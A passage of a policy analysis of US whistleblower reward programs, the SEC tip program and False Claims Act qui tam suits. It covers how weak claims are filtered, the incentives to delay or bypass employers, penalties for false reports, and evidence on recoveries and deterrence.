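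If the government instead receives 100 accurate reports and 400 inaccurate ones, and can investigate only 50 chosen at random, each cheat has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected penalty falls to $2 million, and cheating is profitable again. (The paper gives $4 million because it uses the share of investigations that find fraud, 20%, as the chance of catching a cheat. Both figures are below $6 million, so the conclusion is the same.) Larger awards can therefore increase fraud if they attract so many inaccurate reports that the government investigates fewer of the accurate ones.

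Reducing the burden of reporting has a similar effect. If reporting carried no burden, both thresholds would fall to zero, and even a tiny award would attract everyone with a rumor. Casey and Niblett raise this objection to the SEC program, which lets people report anonymously and without suing.

A cost that only losers pay filters claims better, because people with strong evidence rarely expect to lose. If a losing employee in the example had to pay another $300,000, the threshold for weak evidence would rise from 12.5% to 26%, while the threshold for strong evidence would stay at 1.25%. A 25% award would then attract only reports backed by strong evidence. Qui tam suits impose costs of this kind. A relator with a weak case will probably have to continue without the Justice Department and pay for the litigation, and a court can order the loser to pay some of the other side's costs.

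### How well the cost argument holds up

The real qui tam program pays far more than the example does. Courts triple the damages, so the company would owe $60 million, and a relator who litigates alone receives at least 25% of that, or $15 million. For someone with weak evidence, a 10% chance of $15 million is worth $1.5 million, so losing would have to cost about $1.4 million on top of the $250,000 to discourage them from suing.

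Few employees could pay that much, but most do not have to because their lawyers work for a share of the award. The lawyer then decides whether the case is worth pursuing. A lawyer who takes 40% of the award would receive $6 million from a win, so a 10% chance of winning is worth $600,000. If the case would take more than $600,000 worth of work, the lawyer should turn the client away. Casey and Niblett treat lawyers as an additional filter for this reason. But a lawyer with 30 cases can withstand losing most of them, while an employee is risking their only career. Lawyers may therefore accept cases with a low chance of success that a cautious employee paying the legal fees would not pursue.

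The argument also assumes that employees know how strong their evidence is, but a nurse who never sees the bills may not. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that a cautious person with strong evidence might not sue if losing is expensive. Costs that fall on losers thus discourage some of the insiders the program most needs. They also do little to stop an employee who wants revenge and would enjoy seeing the company investigated even if it had done nothing wrong.

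An insider who sends the SEC a tip may still lose their job if the employer guesses who sent it, so insiders face some of the same risks as relators. Outsiders face almost none, and the two mass filers are an extreme example of what this allows. The objection that tipsters have little to lose is therefore stronger for outsiders than for insiders.

A bad tip also costs much less than a bad lawsuit, although in the model the government spends $1 million checking either one. SEC staff can discard a hopeless tip after reading it, while the Justice Department investigates suits under seal for more than a year on average, and the defendant may then spend heavily on lawyers. The SEC could therefore receive a far higher proportion of bad reports than the courts and still waste less money on them.

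The serious danger is that staff discard a good tip. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, sent the SEC information about Bernard Madoff's investment fund over nine years. He showed that there were not enough options in the world for Madoff's claimed strategy to be real. The SEC failed to act on this, and the fund turned out to be an enormous Ponzi scheme. Casey and Niblett cite the case as evidence that overloaded staff use crude tests. But the case predates the reward program, so rewards did not cause the overload. The agency failed to recognize a strong tip, and charging Markopolos a fee to submit it would not have solved that problem.

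Finally, the cost of bringing a claim can separate good claims from bad ones only if the people who file know something others don't. Casey and Niblett make this point about shareholder lawsuits, where lawyers typically work from public news. The lawyers don't know which cases are good, so they file many and hope for a large win. Raising the cost then favors firms with more money rather than better information. The same would apply to companies that file qui tam suits after searching public payment data.

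### Sorting by SEC staff

The SEC does most of its filtering after reports arrive. It received about 49 tips per working day in fiscal 2021 and 108 in fiscal 2025, or about 60 excluding the two mass filers. Staff have to decide quickly which tips to investigate, and nobody outside the agency can check how many good tips they miss.

The SEC told Congress that in fiscal 2025 it issued 198 preliminary rejections of award claims through a summary procedure for simpler claims and 114 through the ordinary process. It issued 82 preliminary recommendations in favor of an award. The summary procedure lets staff spend more time on claims that might succeed.

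The SEC can also permanently ban people from the program if they submit three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or that have no plausible connection between their tip and the case. It banned five claimants in fiscal 2025.

The five bans may understate how many people abused the program, since someone can submit two groundless award claims without risking a ban. The rule also covers only award claims, so a person can send thousands of useless tips without being banned. The five people banned may not have made false accusations, since a person could be banned for repeatedly requesting a share of fines in cases they knew nothing about.

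### Sorting by the Justice Department

The Justice Department filters qui tam suits mainly by choosing which to join. Casey and Niblett cite legal scholar David Kwok's tally of the results of suits up to September 2009.

| Department's decision | Suits | Ended in a settlement or judgment for the government | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 1,134 | 1,076 | 95% |
| Declined | 3,920 | 239 | 6% |
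| All | 5,054 | 1,315 | 26% |

The Justice Department joined 22% of these suits. *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* (Hutt and Dolinsky, 2011), written for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, puts the figure at about 23% and stresses that most suits recover nothing. Some critics argue that suits the department declines are probably meritless, or that relators should have no right to continue them.

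The gap between 95% and 6% is too large to come from picking suits at random. The department may be good at recognizing strong suits, or its support may turn uncertain suits into winning ones. It has more investigators than a private lawyer, and the government can threaten to bar a company from future federal contracts, which could destroy a company that depends on them. Some of the gap may also arise because the department joins certain suits only once a settlement is near.

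Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, examined these explanations using more than 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011. The study found that the department is largely able to judge a suit's merits, with little evidence that party politics influences its decisions. But it also found that the department considers more than merit. The department joins fewer suits when its resources are stretched, and it is more likely to join suits brought by experienced lawyers. It is also less likely to join suits against Fortune 100 companies and leading defense contractors, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freemon Engstrom on Qui Tam*.

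An employee with good evidence may therefore be turned down for reasons unrelated to it, such as the defendant being one of the country's largest companies or the employee's lawyer never having handled a qui tam suit. Engstrom suggests that the award scale makes this worse. Relators receive a larger share of the recovery when the government declines a suit, so the government has a financial reason to join strong suits that experienced lawyers could have won alone. This leaves fewer staff for good suits with struggling lawyers.

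The department's refusal to join a suit can also cause it to fail. Judges often take the refusal as a sign that the case is weak. In 2011, for example, the Fifth Circuit remarked that claims against more than 400 defendants "presumably lacked merit" because the government had joined the suit against only seven others. Relators' lawyers know this and may drop a suit they would otherwise have pursued. Engstrom advises courts to be very cautious about drawing such conclusions, which seems right because many other factors affect the department's decision.

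Of the 1,315 successful suits in Kwok's count, 239 (18%) were ones that the Justice Department had declined to join. None of these would have succeeded if relators had been unable to continue without the department. They may have been smaller on average, but the $1.64 billion verdict against Janssen also came in a declined suit.

### The power to dismiss

If the department thinks a suit is baseless, it can ask a court to dismiss it, as it did with Brook Jackson's, but it has rarely done so. The lawyers Bucholtz and Haas counted "only a handful" of uses of this power since the 1986 amendments, and dismissals were also rare in Engstrom's data, which run up to 2011. In 2018 the department adopted a policy with specific criteria for when to seek dismissal, according to *Does DOJs Qui Tam Dismissal Policy Go Far Enough* (2023) by the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. The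 foundation says the department had previously used the power mostly when a suit seriously harmed its own interests or those of another agency.

The department may dismiss few suits because few are baseless, or because it finds it easier to decline a bad suit and leave the defendant to fight it. Opposing a relator in court takes staff time, and most declined suits fail anyway. The defendant still has to pay for a defense, so business groups have a reasonable complaint about suits that the department privately considers worthless.

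The government's power to dismiss suits seems most useful against people who file in bulk, because a Justice Department lawyer who has studied one of several similar suits can assess the others with much less work. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) describes eleven nearly identical suits filed in different courts by related companies, at least one of which existed only to bring its suit. The government called that company a "professional relator" and sought to dismiss all eleven.

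Not all repeat relators are like this. Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that they win less often than people who sue once, but recover substantially more when they win. Nuisance suits filed to extract small settlements would probably produce small recoveries, so these relators seem more likely to be pursuing large, risky cases. Such cases can benefit the government overall even though more of them fail.

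*Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) reports from the same study that business competitors show the opposite pattern, often succeeding but recovering little. Engstrom suggests that some may be using the False Claims Act as part of a wider commercial dispute. Competitors succeed more often than repeat filers, but their suits may do less for the public, so success rates alone don't reliably show whether suits are useful or abusive.

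### What the failed suits tell us

The outcome of a suit does not prove whether the accusation was true. A company may pay $500,000 to settle a baseless suit that would cost $2 million to defend. A suit over real fraud may fail because the relator lacked the documents to prove it, ran out of money, or sued after a colleague had already done so. Roughly three quarters of suits fail, but we do not know how many fail for each of these reasons.

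Many reports come to nothing even when the people making them are not paid. In 2010, Australia's benefits agency received about 2,100 anonymous calls a week from people who suspected someone of claiming too much and who got no reward for calling. The calls led the agency to review more than 43,000 cases, and it reduced payments in 7,954 of them, or about 18%, according to figures in *Noise Reduction*. This percentage is not directly comparable with the 26% for qui tam suits, because benefit claims differ greatly from corporate fraud and reducing a payment is easier than winning a lawsuit.

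The share of suits that settled did not fall after the court rulings that raised payouts. This is some evidence against the concern from the cost model that larger rewards could make the problem of weak claims worse, at least for increases of that size.

Hutt and Dolinsky proposed limiting awards to $15 million, mainly to prevent overpayment, which they estimated at $674 million or more in the ten largest cases. They relied partly on the interviews in which all 26 relators denied that money had motivated them. Taxpayers Against Fraud replied in *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012) that relators' awards would stop growing once recoveries passed $94 million, and that the Chamber had offered no evidence that relators would file as many suits under the limit.

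The limit would do little to filter out weak claims. Suits that settled brought in $19 million on average, far below $94 million, so a typical weak suit would offer the same award as before. The limit would make suits with little chance of success against the largest companies less appealing, but it would also make strong suits against them less appealing, and those may need years of expensive work by private lawyers.

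### Lawyers who turn clients away

A lawyer paid by results has good reason to refuse a client whose story seems invented, but may also refuse one whose report is true but unprofitable. Suppose an accountant has solid evidence of a fraud that would bring $2 million in SEC sanctions. The maximum award is $600,000, of which a lawyer charging 40% would receive $240,000. If there is a one-in-four chance that the agency takes up the tip and wins, the expected fee is $60,000. Many lawyers would decline to spend several years on a case for that amount.

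Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues that the SEC depends heavily on these private decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022) summarizes his evidence, which comes from records of every successful tipster up to 2020 in the SEC's program and a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The SEC gave tipsters with lawyers twice as many awards as those without, and five times as much money in total, so their average award was about two and a half times as large. One law firm's clients received a fifth of all the money, and clients of former SEC lawyers received about a quarter.

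Platt concludes that the agencies have outsourced the sorting of tips to a small group of well-connected lawyers whom nobody supervises. The lawyers' fees, usually 30% to 40% of the award plus costs, may also discourage insiders from reporting. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken as much as $300 million by 2020, enough to roughly quadruple the SEC's tip-sorting staff.

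There are several possible explanations for why awards are so concentrated. Experienced lawyers may attract the best cases and reject the rest. They may also know how to present evidence so that a busy investigator sees its importance, which would help the agency as well as the client. Or staff may give special attention to former colleagues, in which case good tips from strangers may go unread. Platt's records cover only people who won, so they do not show how often tips from each group failed. Even with complete success rates, it would be hard to tell whether a group did better because of its evidence or its connections.

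Platt does offer some evidence of special access. Several former SEC officials who now represent whistleblowers have publicly said they stay in close touch with the agency's investigators and use these relationships to get confidential information. Platt also notes a $14 million award that, according to Bloomberg, went to a man whom SEC staff considered ineligible. His lawyer was the former SEC official whose clients have dominated the program. One award cannot establish favoritism, but the lawyers' accounts are a good reason for the SEC to publish more about how it handles tips.

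The companies under investigation hire former SEC lawyers too. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, the interviewer suggested that these lawyers might be at least as common on the defense side, and Platt agreed. A rule that barred them from representing whistleblowers but not companies would therefore put whistleblowers at a disadvantage.

Qui tam suits show a similar pattern. Engstrom found that former Justice Department prosecutors who now represent relators are far more likely than other lawyers to persuade the department to join a suit. However, they handled few cases, and their successful cases recovered less for the government than those of other lawyers. If they were better at finding important frauds, we might expect larger recoveries. But specialist firms in general seem to help expose larger frauds, so experience and connections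 may have different effects.

Lawyers may also filter SEC tips less carefully than lawsuits. Casey and Niblett point out that advising on a weak anonymous tip costs a lawyer almost nothing, so the lawyer has less reason to refuse. Protecting its reputation gives a firm that deals with the agency every month a reason to screen tips, but this doesn't apply to a lawyer who expects to send only one.

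### When rewards need penalties for lies

Filters based on cost and profit affect honest and dishonest people alike. A penalty for lying could target dishonest people more precisely, if courts can tell a lie from a mistake. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) work out how large such a penalty should be. In their basic model, an employee who accuses a company receives an award if the court convicts it and a penalty if the court acquits it. Courts sometimes convict innocent companies and acquit guilty ones.

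An employee of an innocent company has a financial reason to lie if

chance of wrongful conviction × award > chance of acquittal × penalty

Suppose the award is $5 million and courts convict 10% of innocent companies. A lie then has a 10% chance of the award and a 90% chance of the penalty, so lying loses money on average if the penalty exceeds about $556,000. But too large a penalty would also silence honest employees. If courts acquit 20% of guilty companies, an honest employee has an 80% chance of the award and a 20% chance of the penalty, so reporting pays on average only if the penalty is below $20 million. Any penalty between these amounts would discourage lies and still encourage true reports.

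The range depends on how accurate the courts are. If they made the wrong decision 40% of the time in both kinds of case, the penalty would have to be between $3.3 million and $7.5 million. At 50%, a trial would be no better than a coin toss and no penalty would work. The paper concludes that countries with unreliable courts should not adopt such programs. Requiring stronger proof before conviction protects innocent companies but lets more guilty ones escape, and only greater accuracy reduces both errors.

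Retaliation complicates the choice. Suppose that anyone who reports loses $500,000, whether or not the accusation is true. At an award of $5 million, that loss alone would make the lie in the example unprofitable. But an honest employee would now need an award of at least $625,000 to come forward, even with no penalty for losing. If a government raised the award to $20 million to overcome fear of retaliation, lying would become profitable again unless the penalty exceeded about $1.7 million. Few employees have that much money, so the paper argues that large awards require criminal penalties, such as prison for perjury.

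In the basic model, everyone whose accusation fails is punished, including people who told the truth. In a variant, a separate trial decides whether the employee lied. This is closer to American law, under which people submit SEC tips under penalty of perjury and can go to prison for knowingly false statements but not for honest mistakes. A separate trial protects honest employees better, but it weakens the threat of punishment because prosecutors have to prove what the employee knew.

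Buccirossi and colleagues say that fabricated reports do not seem to have been a major problem in the United States. They rely partly on the agencies that run the programs, which have an interest in saying so, and undetected lies would not appear in any statistics. But the model gives a reason to think they may be right about SEC tips. A liar is paid only if the agency investigates, believes the story, and wins or settles a case for more than $1 million. If the chance of that is 1%, a penalty of just over $50,000 would make lying for a $5 million award unprofitable. The risk is probably greater in qui tam suits, because a relator can continue after the government loses interest, and an innocent company may settle because it costs less than a trial.

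## Whether rewards delay reports or bypass the employer

Rewards give insiders an incentive to delay reporting, but it is weaker than it first appears, and there is little evidence that many act on it. Both programs pay a percentage of the recovery, which usually grows while a fraud continues, so an insider who waits another year might receive a larger award. Employers also complain that awards lead insiders to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem itself, but most insiders seem to tell their employer first.

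### When waiting pays

Suppose an insider could report a fraud today and the government would recover R. If the insider waits a month, the recovery grows by g. With an award share of s, that adds s × g to the award. But there is a chance, h, that someone else exposes the fraud during the month and the insider gets nothing. Waiting also postpones the payment, which costs a fraction r of its value each month. The expected loss from waiting is therefore about (h + r) × s × R. Waiting pays as long as s × g is larger than this loss, and dividing both amounts by s × R gives a stopping rule:

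wait while g / R > h + r

The insider should wait while the recovery's monthly growth rate exceeds the risk of losing the race plus the discount rate.

Suppose a fraud has reached $10 million and grows by $0.5 million a month, and the government would recover exactly the size of the fraud. Each month there is a 2% chance that a colleague, an auditor or a journalist exposes the fraud first, and the insider discounts future money by 1% a month. At first the fraud grows by 5% a month, which is more than the combined 3%, so waiting raises the expected value of the award today. Because the monthly dollar increase is fixed, the growth rate falls as the fraud gets larger. It reaches 3% after about 13 months, when the fraud is about $16.7 million. The table shows what a 20% award would be worth today, on average, for different reporting dates.

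| Month of report | Size of fraud | Monthly growth | Chance that nobody else has reported | Value today of a 20% award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 5.0% | 100% | $2.00 million |
| 6 | $13 million | 3.8% | 89% | $2.17 million |
| 13 | $16.5 million | 3.0% | 77% | $2.23 million |
| 20 | $20 million | 2.5% | 67% | $2.19 million |
| 30 | $25 million | 2.0% | 55% | $2.02 million |

Waiting until the best date is worth only $230,000 more to the insider than reporting at once, a gain of about 12%, and it carries a 23% chance of receiving nothing. A cautious person would report much sooner, and many would not wait at all. But if the insider does wait, the fraud could grow by $6.5 million at the public's expense.

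In *Whistle Blowing*, an economic analysis of the False Claims Act, Depoorter and De Mot (2004) describe this as a gap between private and social incentives. In their model, an award tied to the recovery lets a fraud run longer than is best for society. They argue that competition between potential whistleblowers helps but cannot fully solve the problem, because stigma and poorer job prospects also deter the competitors. Those costs keep h low in the stopping rule.

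The award share drops out of the rule because it scales the gain and the loss equally. Treble damages also drop out because they triple both R and g. A program that pays 30% therefore gives no more reason to wait than one that pays 10%.

If reporting has a personal cost, C, a larger share, s, can even shorten the wait, contrary to what some critics expect. Waiting postpones that cost, and avoids it if someone else exposes the fraud. If p is the chance that a report succeeds, the cost adds C / (p × s) to the size the fraud should reach before the insider reports. With a cost of $100,000 and a 20% chance of success, a 10% share adds $5 million to that size and ten months to the wait. A 30% share adds only $1.7 million and a little over three months.

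How the fraud grows matters more. If it grew by a steady 5% a month, the growth rate would always exceed 3%, and the insider would never have a financial reason to stop waiting. Few frauds can grow that fast for long. Because the SEC pays a percentage of what it collects, an insider who waits while the managers of a Ponzi scheme spend investors' money may receive a smaller award. The SEC also warns that with delay, evidence becomes harder to get and legal time limits can expire. And someone who keeps processing false invoices for 13 months may become culpable in the fraud.

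### Penalties and caps

A government can shorten the wait by reducing the award for late reports. If the insider loses a fraction f of the award for each month of delay, waiting pays only while

g / R > h + r + f

If f is 1%, the threshold in the example rises from 3% to 4%, and the insider stops waiting when the fraud reaches $12.5 million, after five months instead of 13. If f is 2%, the threshold equals the initial growth rate of 5%, so the insider gains nothing by waiting even one month.

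The SEC penalizes unreasonable delay, but not on a fixed monthly schedule. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says the delays that the SEC penalizes are typically longer than a year, because the agency also encourages people to try their company's internal channels first. If an insider in the example could count on a full year without a penalty, the best date would move only from month 13 to month 12. A penalty that starts so late mainly affects people who wait several years.

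In smaller cases a penalty can cost much more, because an unreasonable delay also removes the presumption of a 30% award. The SEC (2026) withheld the presumption from one claimant for this reason. Suppose the SEC would collect the full amount of the fraud in the example, and losing the presumption would reduce the share from 30% to 20%. A 31% chance that the agency would call a 13-month delay unreasonable would then create an expected loss equal to the gain from waiting.

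A cap instead stops the award from growing. *Whistle-Blowing for Profit* (Carson, Verdu and Wokutch, 2008) proposed limiting relators' awards to between $1 million and $1.5 million when the government intervenes, and between $1.5 million and $2 million when it declines. The limits would rise with inflation, and a judge or jury could make an exception for someone who had suffered unusually severe harm.

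Capping awards at $1.5 million would remove the reason to wait in large frauds but only shorten the wait in small ones. With a 20% share, the award stops growing once the recovery reaches $7.5 million, so an insider who knows of a $10 million fraud would gain nothing by waiting. In a $2 million fraud that grows by $0.5 million a month, the cap would shorten the most profitable wait from 29 months to 11.

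But a cap this low would also remove much of the reason to report a large fraud. Most relators in the pharmaceutical cases felt undercompensated, even with a median of $3 million after fees and taxes. An executive who earns $500,000 a year might not risk a career for $1.5 million before fees. Reducing awards for each month of delay seems better, because people who report promptly could still receive the full award. But somebody would have to establish when the insider first knew enough to report.

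### Whether insiders really wait

There is little evidence that insiders deliberately let frauds grow. The accusation goes back at least to the early 1990s, when critics of the False Claims Act said it encouraged employees to hide fraud until their awards would be largest. Relators' lawyers replied that they needed the time to prepare complicated cases against sophisticated companies while protecting their clients from retaliation. Carson and colleagues saw no evidence that strategic waiting happened often, and they treated its cost as insignificant when they weighed the law's costs and benefits. They were relying on judgment, because they had no data on when relators first learned of the frauds.

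The closest thing to a count of delayed reports is the number of awards the SEC reduces for unreasonable delay. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards, and 48 people received awards that year. It had reduced three the year before, according to Outten & Golden, another law firm that represents whistleblowers. If each reduction affected one person, about a sixth of the recipients in 2025 had waited too long in the agency's view. That share is too large to dismiss, but these people did not necessarily wait in order to get a larger award. People also delay because they are afraid, because they are not sure that what they have seen is illegal, or because a manager has promised to deal with it.

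The dates of a case rarely show whether the prospect of a reward delayed the report. James Hicks sued PeopleSoft more than three years after the company fired him, which could reflect patience, fear or a long search for a lawyer. In the pharmaceutical cases, only six of the 26 relators had set out to file a qui tam suit, so most were probably not timing their reports to get a larger award. But those who waited until someone else had reported first do not appear among successful relators or SEC award recipients. A better test would compare how long insiders waited to report a fraud under different award rules.

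Carson and colleagues also argue that waiting to report would do little harm even if it were more common. They say that people mercenary enough to let a fraud grow would probably not report it without an award, and that a late report is better than none. The harm to the government is financial, so a later recovery can repair it. They accept that this argument would not apply to safety hazards, where people might die during the delay.

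The argument reasonably defends having awards, but it doesn't show that the award should grow with the size of the fraud. An insider who waits for a percentage might have reported promptly for a fixed sum, or for a percentage that fell over time. A later recovery repairs the harm only if the case succeeds and the money is still there. Most qui tam suits fail, and when investors are the victims, their losses may be permanent.

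### Losing the race to the government

Reporting first matters greatly in both programs. Under the first-to-file bar, a relator gets nothing if a colleague sues first. In the example, waiting is profitable at the start only if the monthly risk of losing the race is below 4%. Two colleagues who also know about the fraud, each with a 2% chance of reporting it in any month, are enough to eliminate the gain. Strategic delay is therefore most likely where only one person has the evidence, or where the others who have it are too frightened to use it.

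To qualify for an award, an SEC tipster also has to submit information before receiving a request for it. When the SEC proposed this rule in 2010, it said it wanted people to come forward early and not wait until investigators "come knocking on the door". The request can come from the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or certain regulatory bodies. Only a request made to the tipster or their representative counts, so an insider can't know when one will arrive. Someone who has already volunteered the same information to one of the other authorities remains eligible if the SEC then asks for it.

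The list does not include newspapers. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*, the court found he was not entitled to an award because he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

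The same court explained the reasoning in an earlier ruling. A person the court calls John Doe told the news media about misconduct at a large company, and the SEC opened an investigation because of the news reports. Within days, a congressional committee asked Doe for an interview, and SEC staff contacted Doe in the following months. Doe cooperated for a time but did not file the SEC's tip form until more than 11 months after that first contact. The SEC successfully prosecuted the company but refused Doe an award.

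Judge Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, upheld the rule, noting that whistleblowers lose nothing by talking to the press if they also give the information to the SEC or a listed authority before it contacts them. But the court told the SEC to reconsider Doe's request for an exemption. The SEC had refused in a footnote, saying an exemption would not encourage people to come forward early, and the court found this explanation inadequate. Doe lost a request for a rehearing in June 2026 and then asked for more time to petition the Supreme Court (*Doe Application for Extension to File Cert*, 2026).

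Whistleblowers can lose an SEC award by going to the media before the agency. Whistleblower Network News' *Media First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* describes Fixler, who went to the media first, then helped the SEC for years, and was denied an award. The agency fined Deutsche Bank $19 million, so an award would have been between $1.9 million and $5.7 million. Fixler has appealed the denial.

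If the rule is meant to prevent strategic waiting, it is rather poorly suited to people like these. Doe did not withhold the evidence to let the recovery grow. A deadline speeds up only people who know about it, and Doe said that nobody mentioned a possible award until a new lawyer did. The press reports also led the SEC to the case as surely as a tip would have, though the agency can reasonably answer that its staff may miss a newspaper article.

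### The Justice Department's early payment

Another way to encourage prompt reports is to pay something sooner. Most government programs pay only after a case and any appeals have ended. On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which offers $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. Recipients can still receive a larger reward later if the case leads to large penalties or forfeitures. The program covers health care offenses and fraud against some federal benefit programs, including those of the agriculture, labor, housing and education departments.

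The department says more certainty about the amount and timing of the payment will encourage people to report promptly. This seems likely for someone with little savings. For a person who earns the median salary of $50,600, the payment is worth two to seven months' pay, and it could arrive years before a percentage award. But prosecutors still need time to bring charges, and the tipster receives nothing if they never do.

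The payment does much less to stop strategic waiting in a large fraud. It doesn't grow with the fraud, so it gives no reason to wait, but the later percentage award still rewards waiting. In the example, adding a guaranteed $30,000 to the 20% award would bring the best reporting date forward by only about nine days. The payment will probably matter most in smaller frauds, where whistleblowers can't expect a large award. In those cases, a modest payment might also weaken a moral motive to report without being large enough to replace it. The program is too new for any evidence on its results.

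### Reports that go past the employer

An award for going to the government could also draw reports away from the company's own compliance staff. This would be a loss where honest managers would stop the misconduct within days. According to Carson and colleagues, most writers on the ethics of whistleblowing think an employee should normally exhaust internal channels before reporting outside the company.

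Yet most whistleblowers report internally first. Iwasaki (2025) says that many surveys find this even where the reward does not depend on reporting internally. For example, a Pfizer employee found that the company was marketing its drug Bextra for uses that the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve. The employee complained internally and filed a qui tam suit only after the marketing continued. The court rulings that raised relators' payouts had no clear effect on internal reporting.

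Internal reports are also evidence against the idea that insiders wait for frauds to grow. An insider who cared only about the size of the award would tell nobody at work, because telling a manager may end the fraud and stop the award from growing, or lead the company to confess first.

The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting without requiring it. It gives insiders credit for using the company's own reporting system. Under its 120-day rule, an insider who reports to the company's compliance staff and sends the SEC the same information within 120 days can also receive credit for a case that began with the internal report. This gives the company about four months to respond before the insider has to decide whether to go to the SEC.

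A whistleblower who misses the deadline can lose the whole award. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2026), an employee complained internally about her employer. The company passed her allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and collected a penalty. She sent the agency her information only afterward. She argued that her complaint had led to the penalty, but the court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay her, because she had given the agency nothing before it acted.

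Her employer did what defenders of internal reporting hope for, but she received nothing from the SEC. Employees who hear about her case may contact the agency sooner. A company's inquiry can easily take longer than four months, so even someone who trusts the compliance department has a financial reason to go to the SEC before the inquiry ends. The False Claims Act has no comparable grace period, so a relator who waits for an internal inquiry risks a colleague filing first.

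Bypassing the company can be the better choice. Carson and colleagues point out that once a fraud has taken money from the government, stopping the fraud is not enough, and repayment is much more likely if the government knows. If managers are only considering a fraud, there is nothing to recover yet, and an internal warning makes more sense. Carson and colleagues also suggest that companies could pay for internal reports that stop fraud. Some companies already pay employees for reporting thefts from the company, but they have less reason to pay for reports of frauds that make them money.

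Legal protection can push employees towards the SEC even when they have no interest in an award. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Supreme Court held in February 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a supervisor and is fired for it is not covered, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may still help. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) warned companies that the ruling encouraged employees to go to the agency before, or instead of, raising concerns at work.

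Tips to the SEC rose nearly 18%, from 4,484 in fiscal 2017 to 5,282 in fiscal 2018, and the agency said the ruling might be part of the reason. But tips had already been growing by about 8% a year since 2012, so perhaps half of the increase would have happened anyway. The SEC also announced its two largest awards to date that year, including $83 million for three people in March, which may also have encouraged tips. And the totals include tips from outsiders, who don't work for the company they report. The ruling may well have changed what some employees did, but these figures don't show how many.

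An employee can largely avoid the conflict by sending the SEC a tip and telling the company on the same day. This secures the Dodd-Frank protection, may earn credit for using the internal system, and avoids a delay that the SEC could penalize. But the employee has to know the rules before speaking to anyone at work.

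## Whether rewarded reports recover money and deter fraud

The False Claims Act brings in far more money than the government spends on relators' suits, and both reward programs probably also deter some fraud. The size of that deterrent effect is much less certain, because nobody can count the frauds that managers decided not to commit. Researchers have to infer the effect from company accounts or public spending, and the largest estimate depends mostly on one case.

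### The record year

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, the highest total in the law's history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of this came from qui tam suits. The total since 1986 is more than $85 billion.

Much of the 2025 total is still uncollected, however. Six cases made up nearly 60% of it, and the defendants in three of them are appealing judgments worth more than $2.8 billion, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One is the $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen. The others seem to be a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark and a $948.8 million verdict against Omnicare for dispensing drugs in care homes without valid prescriptions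 (described in JD Supra's *DOJ’s 2025 False Claims Act Report Cites $6.8 Billion in Recoveries*). If all three companies won their appeals, the year's total would fall to about $4 billion.

The appeals also help explain why relators received so little. Their awards came to about $330 million, or 6.2% of the qui tam total, although the law normally entitles them to at least 15%. TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that relators have received no share of the Janssen and CVS judgments while the appeals continue.

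A judgment can also be much larger than the government's loss. The Janssen judgment consists of $360 million in treble damages and $1.28 billion in penalties for nearly 160,000 false claims, according to Bloomberg Government. The damages were $120 million before tripling, so the company would pay almost 14 times what the government lost. Yearly recoveries are therefore a poor measure of how much fraud the program uncovers. They also include some money that government investigators might have recovered without a relator.

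### Why fewer reports can be good news

Recoveries come after a fraud has done its damage. If rewards make managers afraid that an insider will report them, some frauds never start, and a successful program may then receive fewer reports.

Suppose 1,000 companies commit fraud and insiders report 10% of them, or 100 frauds. A new reward raises that share to 12%, and managers at 200 of the companies decide fraud is now too risky. Insiders then report 12% of the remaining 800 frauds, or 96. Reports have fallen by 4%, even though the reward has made insiders more willing to report and reduced fraud by a fifth. If the reward had deterred nobody, reports would have risen to 120.

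A fall in reports could mean either that there is less fraud or that insiders have lost faith in the program. To tell which, researchers need a measure of fraud that doesn't depend on reports.

### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee had no obvious comparison group, because the SEC program covered all listed American companies at almost the same time. They used state law to create one. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. State pension funds own shares in listed companies, so a company that inflates its profits may be defrauding a state, and an insider who exposes it could earn an award under that state's law.

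Companies in those funds' portfolios had therefore faced the risk that someone would report them for a reward before 2011, while other companies first faced it under Dodd-Frank. The study covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches. After the SEC program began, the estimated likelihood of fraud at newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies in the funds' portfolios, depending on the statistical model.

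In another test, the estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 11.5% after companies became exposed to one of the broad state laws, and it fell more where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. This pattern makes the main result more believable, because a nationwide improvement in accounting would not by itself produce it.

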